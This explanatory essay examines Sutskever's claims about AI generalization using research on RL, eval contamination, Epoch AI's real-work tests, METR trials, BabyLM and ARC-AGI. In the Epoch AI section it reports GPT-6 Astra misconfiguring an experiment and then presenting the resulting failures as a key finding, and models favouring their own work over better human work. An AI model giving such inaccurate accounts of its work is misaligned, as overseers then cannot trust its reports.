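Yue, Chen and colleagues tested something close to Sutskever's whimsical explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after RL on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

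In a hypothetical example, a model before RL has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, so in 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. RL then raises its success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers the other to zero. The model is now far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem. The bug loop would fit this pattern, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to two wrong repairs will tend to alternate between them.

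Other experiments suggest that the narrowing depends on how models are trained. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual on 136,000 problems from five areas, including logic puzzles and instruction following as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gain over to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while those trained with RL generally kept or improved their other abilities.

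That last result counts against Sutskever's whimsical explanation, because RL narrowed the models less than the other method did. All three studies used models much smaller than those the leading companies sell, and none measured what he meant by "unaware". His explanation is still plausible for RL on a narrow set of tasks, but it has little support as a claim about RL in general.

### Do models only know the test?

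The simplest way for an eval to mislead is contamination, where the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving models a popular arithmetic eval and more than a thousand new problems written to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word. The scores of the leading models of the time dropped very little.

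This is reassuring about memorization, but it doesn't test Sutskever's explanation. A model trained on huge numbers of arithmetic problems will do well on both the old set and the new one, because both contain the same kind of problem. To detect training aimed at the evals, someone has to test the model on a kind of task its developers didn't have in mind.

A video game came closer to doing this. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe tests of AI models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Because models' training data includes a lot about such an old game, Epoch AI's researchers also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest difficulty.

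That setting is easier than the original's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but comparing Astra with the best human players roughly corrects for this. They win an estimated 85% of games at the hardest setting of the original and about 95% in the sequel. Astra won about a fifth as often as they did in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, so its skill carried over to a game it could have read much less about. This is some evidence against the view that models can do only what they have practised, although the sequel is similar to the original.

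### Tests made from real work

Epoch AI has also tested models directly on work its own staff do. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

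In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. But Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, and the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the work.

One failure resembles the unawareness that Sutskever had in mind. Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human research assistant would usually have checked the setup for a fault first.

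The models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked to make a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, it included too much information, whereas a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

A second round, published on 17 November, provides the best evidence that models can score well on evals and still fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and four others. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing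 a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

If one company had trained its model more closely for the evals, Sutskever's account would explain a 17-point difference between models with nearly equal benchmark scores. But this is one pair of models at one organization, and the result doesn't show why Astra did worse.

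Another test reverses the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks made with 14 specialist companies in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. Its predecessor was similarly uneven, with a record score in mathematics but a lower score than Fable 5.1 in software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Real work is too varied for any one set of tasks to represent all of it.

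Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) avoids contamination by using private code licensed from companies. Its tasks include getting bills right and moving customers to a new system. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted ten tasks eight times, and the best result in September was 38.8%, by Fable 5.1. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is much lower than models' scores on public coding benchmarks.

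### What OpenAI found in its own laboratory

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, completed the jobs its researchers gave them. In October, they finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents' success rate varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Longer work also needed more supervision. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a researcher four to eight hours.

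These numbers have an advantage over any eval, because the tasks were ones that somebody wanted done. They have a corresponding weakness, because researchers decide what to hand over. If they give agents only what they expect them to manage, the success rate is too flattering, and if growing trust leads them to delegate harder work, the rate understates progress. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had argued for independent evaluation of such claims in May, in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

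### Programmers with and without AI

Evals and success rates don't show whether AI saves anyone time. Shortly before Sutskever's interview, the research group METR measured this in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

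The result fits Sutskever's puzzle, since models were already scoring high on coding evals. It is also a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how much AI helps them.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had been in the original trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

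METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest AI users tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Pay was also lower than the $150 an hour in the first trial, which may have put people off for reasons unrelated to AI.

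The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current models, and the trials don't show how large the benefit has become. If the 18% figure is right, a job that took ten hours now takes a little over eight. That saving is useful but modest for tools that were by then among the best in the world at programming competitions.

### Less mysterious explanations

Sutskever thought the bug loop suggested that "something strange is going on". Several ordinary explanations would also account for part of the gap, even if models generalized well.

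One explanation is that organizations adopt technology slowly. In a blog post updated in October 2026, Dubach argues that faster coding doesn't guarantee faster delivery, because teams still have to agree on requirements, review the code and test it. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a feature, making it three times as fast shortens the whole process by only 20%. Dubach also cites findings by DORA, a research programme at Google, which linked AI use to more frequent but less stable software releases.

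Slow adoption could explain much of the economic lag that Sutskever noticed, and that lag has narrowed as AI companies' revenue has grown. But slow adoption can't explain why a model brings back a bug it removed a minute earlier, or why models fell short at Epoch AI, where staff had set up the accounts and wanted the work done.

Missing context may be a better explanation. Much of what a programmer needs to know isn't in the code, such as which customers depend on a strange feature and why someone added it. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents did so badly at serving code, which has to fit into a large private system. But Epoch AI gave models what a new employee would get, and they still failed. An employee can ask questions and builds up context over months, while a model usually starts afresh each time. This makes it hard to separate a lack of context from an inability to learn on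 the job, which Sutskever considered a fault of the models themselves.

Another possibility is that the evals never measured usefulness. Hong and colleagues point out that people often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, rather than with human workers, and limit them to tasks that are easy to grade. They add that companies sometimes train models for a benchmark, as a school drills its pupils for the SAT. Epoch AI had concluded in February that even benchmarks of economically valuable work used tasks too self-contained for success on them to indicate full automation. In July METR (2026) complained that most tests of AI research either have no human results for comparison or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

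This criticism is right about the evals, but it doesn't fully explain why models fail at ordinary work. Employers also use exams that don't resemble the job, and these are somewhat useful because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who could solve research-level mathematics would almost certainly notice that an experiment had failed because of its settings. If we can't safely assume the same of a model, its abilities are less correlated than a person's, which is close to what Sutskever meant by weak generalization.

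Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked by a computer or against a known answer, and on open-ended ones. RL gives a reason to expect this, because the scores it needs are easy to produce for proofs and programs but hard to produce, and unreliable, for a research plan or a design. Even a team that ignored evals would therefore train mostly on tasks that are easy to score. Since evals also consist largely of such tasks, they would still overstate the model's ability.

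This explanation fits most of the 2026 evidence better than a focus on evals does. It fits the models' success in mathematics and Epoch AI's finding that they were good at data analysis and poor at judgement. It fits OpenAI's results less well, because the agents failed at three-quarters of the serving-code tasks even though engineers can test such code automatically, at least partly. The unevenness, whatever its cause, does harm only when practice on scorable tasks fails to improve performance on other tasks, so this explanation depends on weak generalization as much as Sutskever's does.

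### Does the bug loop still describe current models?

The loop no longer describes everyday coding with the best models, and it was already becoming outdated when Sutskever described it. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that the models of November 2025, the month of the interview, had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now take on many much harder coding problems. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its release and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Both are impressions from enthusiasts, but they are consistent with the doubling of OpenAI's success rate between March and October.

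Better tools have probably helped too. The loop is most likely when a model is given only the user's latest complaint. A coding agent can write one test for the crash and another for the false zero in the report, and run both after every change. If the crash comes back, the test can catch it before it reaches the user.

The underlying weakness is easier to find in work that has no such tests. In July 2026 Epoch AI had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve from the first game to the last, according to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, and they scored far below expert human players.

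A particular failure can disappear within months. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents several of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. By October, Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

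## Do models really generalize much worse than people?

Sutskever considered models' poor generalization the most fundamental problem he raised. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel, calling it "super obvious". He cited no measurements. Researchers have since made several, which support his claim for some kinds of learning and contradict it for others.

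Patel asked why models need so much more data than people. This is a question about sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or attempts a learner needs to acquire a skill. He asked separately why people are so much easier to teach. Young researchers pick up a way of thinking from a mentor who shows them code and talks through problems, without anyone setting them a series of automatically scored tasks. Later, Patel and Sutskever also discussed robustness, meaning how well a skill holds up when conditions change, and Sutskever called people's robustness "really staggering".

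A learner can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Some of the best models of 2026 can figure out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, but their scores drop sharply when a tester changes how the models keep notes.

### A child's hundred million words

The difference in data between people and models is easiest to measure for language. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, a 2026 paper, estimates that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 processed about 11 trillion words, some 110,000 times as many as the child. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but the figures it gives differ by about five.

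The ratio compares how much data each learner received, not how much each needed. Llama 3 also learned some law, chemistry and programming, which nobody would expect it to learn from a child's conversations. Sutskever allowed for this, saying that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply somehow", and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large model takes in as text. A partial answer in Sutskever's remarks is that a young child's experience isn't very varied, because a five-year-old spends most of the time at home. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

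### Training a model on a child's budget

A fairer comparison limits the model to as much text as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited researchers to train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track. The English text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much compute as they like, so the contest isolates the effect of limited data.

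The scores below come from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), which compares a standard network with one that learns during training how to cut words into pieces. Both were limited to 100 million words of training text.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Standard network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer a grammatical sentence to a faulty one | 50% | 74.0% | 78.2% |
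| COMPS | Know which properties belong to which things | 50% | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking | Follow what is where as things change | 20% | 17.5% | 22.3% |

In the grammar test, the model passes an item if it gives "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps". When individual people took the test, they chose the intended sentence about 89% of the time. A model trained on about as many words as a child hears therefore learns a good deal of grammar, though less than a person, and very little about the world.

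The grammar result is the fairer evidence against the model, since children learn about objects largely by handling them. It is also hard to dismiss, because the model trained on its text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. However, the entrants are mostly academic teams training small networks, and a large company might do better if it had a reason to try.

The Chinchilla formula from the discussion of scaling gives a rough idea of how well a network could predict text after training on 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens. The data term is 2.18, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.87. It would typically give the right next token a probability of 2%, compared with 17% for an infinitely large network trained on 15 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much larger amounts of text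 and assumed that the network saw the text only once.

Better training methods do help. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, one of the 2025 winners hid words in the text for the model to fill in, and changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entrants combined this exercise with ordinary next-word prediction. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the hope that such techniques will also make large models cheaper to train. So far, though, a gain of four points on a grammar test counts as a good result, so there is still plenty of room for the kind of discovery Sutskever is looking for.

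### The argument from evolution

People might need so little data because much of the learning happened during evolution. Sutskever took this explanation seriously but argued that it can't be complete.

Sutskever started with abilities that are very old. Our ancestors had to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a baby may be born with a lot that helps it do these things. Researchers call this a prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data. Sutskever pointed out that engineers can make a robot dexterous with a huge amount of simulated practice, but that it seems far out of reach to train one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does. An inherited prior might account for all of that difference.

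Inherited knowledge can't directly explain people's ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. People still learn both, and some become very reliable. Sutskever inferred that "people might have just better machine learning, period", meaning a better general method of learning rather than a large stock of inherited knowledge.

Sutskever first included language among the recent skills, then emphasized mathematics and coding instead. That was sensible, because many linguists think people inherit a capacity for language. But the ratio of 110,000 to 1 comes from language, where evolution may have given children a head start.

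The gap is about as wide in mathematics, by a rough estimate. A student who reads and writes 50 words a minute for 5,000 hours gets through 15 million words. Meta reported that about a quarter of Llama 3's training text was mathematics and reasoning. That is nearly 3 trillion words, almost 200,000 times as many as the student. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five, but that wouldn't change the argument.

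### The teenager at the wheel

Sutskever's best-known example is driving. He agreed with an observation he credited to LeCun, that a teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice.

Ten hours is a low estimate. LeCun's own figure in a 2022 paper was about 20, and many American states require 40 to 50 hours of supervised practice before licensing a teenager. New drivers also crash far more often per mile than experienced ones, so their skill isn't very robust yet. Even 50 hours is very little compared with the practice engineers give self-driving systems.

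Driving is a weak example of general learning, though, because much of it rests on old abilities. The teenager can already see, judge distance and guess what a pedestrian will do. Sutskever made this point himself. He remembered being excited about cars at five, and was pretty sure he could already recognize them well enough to drive. If evolution explains such good vision, then the teenager spends the ten hours learning only the pedals, the wheel and some rules.

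The example works better as an answer to Patel's question about teaching. A learner driver gets no score after each turn, but she notices when the car drifts towards the kerb or when she feels unsure at a junction, and corrects herself. Sutskever attributed this to an inner sense of how well things are going, which he compared to a value function.

### Old brains and new subjects

The argument from evolution has a gap, because evolved priors could help with mathematics even though mathematics is recent. The brain may do mathematics with systems that evolved for something else. In 2016 the neuroscientists Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians while they judged advanced mathematical statements. The active regions were largely those that people use for number and space, not the classic language areas. Dehaene calls this kind of reuse neuronal recycling. Reading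 is another case, since it depends on a part of the visual system that can't have evolved for letters.

Sutskever could reply that recycling is what he means by generalization. If a system that evolved for navigating and comparing amounts can support algebra, then what it learned or inherited carries over unusually well to new situations. The objection therefore changes the explanation of why people learn mathematics from little data, but the difference between people and models remains.

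Anyone trying to build such a learner would want to know whether the inherited part is large and specialized or small and general. The size of the genome favours the second. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. A network with a trillion parameters takes up more than a thousand times as much, even at one byte per parameter. Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like the detailed knowledge in a model's weights, but it could have handed down a good layout for the brain and good rules for learning. Those rules would also be a product of evolution, so Sutskever's view is best understood as a claim about what people inherit.

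His argument also depends on which people models are compared with. He spoke of domains in which "people exhibit great ability, reliability, robustness", but most people don't become reliable mathematicians or programmers. Jens Bennedsen and Michael Caspersen surveyed universities in 2007 and found that about a third of students did not pass their first programming course. Many adults still have trouble with fractions after a decade of mathematics lessons.

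Ordinary learners thus support the claim that people need less data than models better than the claim that people are more robust. A student who fails a programming course has still learned something from a tiny amount of code, while a network trained from scratch on the same textbook and exercises would learn almost nothing. But only the successful minority become highly reliable, often after years of practice, so comparing a model with them means comparing it with exceptional people.

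### Amodei's reply: pretraining stands in for evolution

Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that the difference in data is real but doubts that it matters much. When Patel pressed him on it in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he said that models train on trillions of tokens while humans don't see trillions of words, and that "there is an actual sample efficiency difference here."

His explanation is that a model starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Pretraining has to provide some of what people inherit through evolution as well as what they learn growing up, so he places it somewhere between those two processes. He places in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without changing its weights, between people's long-term and short-term learning.

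On this view, the fair comparison is between a pretrained model and an adult, both facing something new. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It didn't do this very well, but it needed only a handful of examples.

Sutskever's account of pretraining is close to this. When Patel asked whether it resembled childhood or evolution, he answered that it is meant to play both roles, although evolution "might actually have an edge". Sutskever and Amodei differ more about the consequences. Amodei expects broad training and long prompts to be enough for most purposes, while Sutskever thinks a basic principle of learning is missing.

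An economic argument supports the analogy. A company pays for pretraining once and every copy of the model benefits, much as every child benefits from evolution without repeating it. A ratio of 110,000 to 1 matters less if the company doesn't have to repeat pretraining for each new skill.

In-context learning also has limits. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, as many as a child hears in five weeks at the rate given above. Amodei called this kind of learning similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". Patel repeated his objection about RL environments, giving the example of companies that teach a model to use Slack.

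Amodei answered that the purpose of RL training isn't to teach every skill. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it didn't generalize well to other text. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of web text, began to generalize. Amodei expects the same from RL as companies move from mathematics contests to a wide variety of tasks. This is a reasonable forecast from someone who was at OpenAI when it trained both models, but it doesn't fully answer Patel, because a person who has used one messaging program can usually manage the next without practising on hundreds of others.

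### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to the contest Amodei's reply calls for. AI researcher François Chollet designed the series to measure how efficiently a person or machine learns something new. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

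When Sutskever gave his interview, results on this test supported his view. The winning entry in the 2025 competition had scored 24% on puzzles that people can solve without training. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, and the best models from Google and Anthropic at 94.2% and 93.8%. The competition entries, which have to run on limited hardware without internet access, improved almost as much. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner reached 91.25%.

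ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning because the solver has to act. It consists of small video games with no instructions or stated goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and draw only on basic ideas that people share. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and carry this knowledge into harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player uses, so a program that tries everything will do badly even if it finishes.

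The gap between people and models on the games almost disappeared between March and September. ARC Prize (2026) launched the games in March with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." That gap was as large as any test had shown, and at the time it looked like strong evidence for Sutskever's view.

### How people did on the same games

The comparison is unusually careful. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They got one attempt at each game they played, with the same information that the models received. They earned about $130 plus $5 for every game they completed.

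The 100% in the launch announcement means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all. On the 25 games whose results are public, participants made 342 attempts and completed the game in 145 of them (42%). In one game, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed, while in another all ten players succeeded. People had about ten minutes per game on average, so some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time.

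In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 than the typical successful player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who got stuck, so it is a higher standard than one based on everyone who took part.

The organizers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. But they found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

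This is the strongest evidence against Sutskever's claim as he stated it. The organizers counted actions to measure how much experience a player needs, and by that measure a model needed less than people did. It made up for having less experience by doing more computation. A full run of the test cost about $19,000, whereas a participant's time cost roughly $13 per game. Sutskever's claim was about learning, not price, but a method that needs so much computation between moves may not be the one people use.

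### How much did the test setup matter?

Astra's result depended on what information the software around the model preserved. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses each company's own tools, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software compresses long histories to make room. The table combines results from ARC Prize and Faisal.

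| Model | Notes only | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with notes only, at 81.2%.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

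Letting models keep their reasoning seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people don't forget what they were thinking each time they press a button. ARC Prize prefers the stricter setup for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The low scores of early 2026 partly measured a lack of memory, so anyone who took them as a pure measure of learning ability underestimated the models' ability to learn.

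The strict setup also produced odd results. With notes only, Astra scored 35.2% without extended reasoning but 17.5% with a little. People's performance varies too, but a drop like this is a reason to be careful about calling the skill robust.

### Did the models practise for this test as well?

Sutskever's complaint about competitive programming could apply here. The organizers published 25 of the games and the format of the rest, so companies could have built thousands of similar games for RL. A model trained this way would resemble the student who practises for 10,000 hours, while the people in San Francisco could draw only on games they had happened to play before.

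The Decoder raised this possibility in July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, far ahead of earlier models. Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hadn't explained the improvement. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's earlier Fable 5. That suggests some of its gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the actual games. It also isn't evidence about the much higher scores that other models reached later.

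Smaller models also seem to have specialized skill more than general learning ability. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the grid puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. A person who is good at finding the rule behind a set of grids will usually make progress in a game with similar rules.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition and shows more clearly what happens during the test. The entry used an open model and trained no weights on the test games. Its agent tried short sequences of actions, then wrote down which rules it had confirmed and which guesses it had ruled out. When its context filled up, it kept these files and its reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the games in nine hours on a single graphics card.

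That supports Amodei's view that a trained model can learn from what is in front of it. But people designed the procedure of testing guesses and keeping records, whereas a child exploring a new toy does something similar without instructions. Frieder attributes the result to many such design choices rather than to any single component.

Some researchers have left out pretraining, which avoids the question of what it contributed. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the puzzles in the first and easiest ARC-AGI test but only 7% of those in the second. Faisal reports that by December another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on the second test. These networks can only solve grid puzzles, but they show that researchers can get much more out of a small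 set of examples by changing the method, as Sutskever believes.

### Learning over months

The ARC-AGI games are short, and their rules never change. ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI.

Models do much worse on longer and messier tasks. They failed to get better at Earthborne Rangers, a board game with more rules, more chance and a longer gap between a decision and its consequences than a ten-minute puzzle. The models that played it were also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the two results don't contradict each other, but quick learning in the puzzle may not extend to a game that takes an evening.

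Teaching is even harder to test, and the best evidence is anecdotal. Patel told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He said a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript. A human editor might start at the same level but would learn over six months what Patel and his audience like. Patel has no comparable way to help a model improve.

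Amodei replied that a lack of on-the-job experience isn't one of the main complaints he sees about coding agents, because a model can read a whole codebase into its prompt and skip the months a new programmer would spend learning it. Patel thought programming was a special case, since the codebase already stores much of what a worker needs to know. An editor's knowledge of an audience mostly isn't written down. Amodei guessed that in one to three years a model would match an editor with six months' experience, and gave this about even odds.

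Sutskever's claim holds up best for this kind of learning. A person can learn from a raised eyebrow or a vague remark and still apply the lesson half a year later to a video on a different subject. Models in 2026 can learn a surprising amount within a session, including from feedback that nobody has turned into a score, but afterward most keep only what their software saves.

### What if a neuron does more than we think?

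Sutskever had one reservation about using people as proof that better learning is possible. He said human neurons may "do more compute than we think", and if that matters for learning, "things might be more difficult."

An artificial neuron just multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A neuron in the human cortex receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, which can process the signals before they reach the cell body.

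In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much difference this makes. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulation well. When the researchers removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. This suggests that much of the complexity came from those receptors and how they interact with the dendrites.

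Their best network had seven layers of 128 units each, or about 900 units for one neuron. If that ratio were right, a network matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would need nearly 80 trillion units, and even the computers of 2026 might be too small for the kind of learner Sutskever has in mind.

The exchange rate is probably too high. The study measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron exactly, and an exact imitation may include a lot of detail that plays no part in thinking. Predicting the current in a single transistor also takes many calculations, even though the transistor only acts as a switch in a computer. The study modelled how a neuron responds to its inputs, not how it learns, so it doesn't show whether complex neurons are the reason people need so few examples.

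Sutskever thought people's abilities pointed to an undiscovered principle of machine learning, even if neurons turned out to be more powerful than expected. More powerful neurons would mainly increase the computation needed to use that principle on today's chips, though the brain itself runs on about 20 watts.

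## What is a value function, and why did he talk about emotions?

The most concrete improvement to training Sutskever discussed was the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is likely to turn out. He expected it to make reinforcement learning (RL) more efficient, and experiments published in 2026 mostly support this. He also thought people have a remarkably robust value function and that emotions shape it. His claim about people relies on studies of patients with brain damage, and psychologists still debate those studies.

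### One score for thousands of steps

In the simple form of RL that Sutskever criticized, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and every step gets that solution's score. He said this was "ostensibly" how OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 and how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own, R1.

The simplest method of this kind is the policy gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the formula for its direction, and adding a step size turns it into an update:

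θ ← θ + η · R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and η is a small number that sets how far they move.
- R is the final score, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
- sₜ is everything the model has in front of it at step t, and aₜ is the step it takes.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to that step.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the step more likely.
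- Σ adds these changes up over all the steps in the attempt.

R multiplies the whole sum, so a useful step and a pointless one in the same attempt get the same weight. When R is 0, the model learns nothing from the attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a method that also learns from failures. The model tries each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every step of a successful attempt then gets a signal of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and every step of a failed one gets about −0.6.

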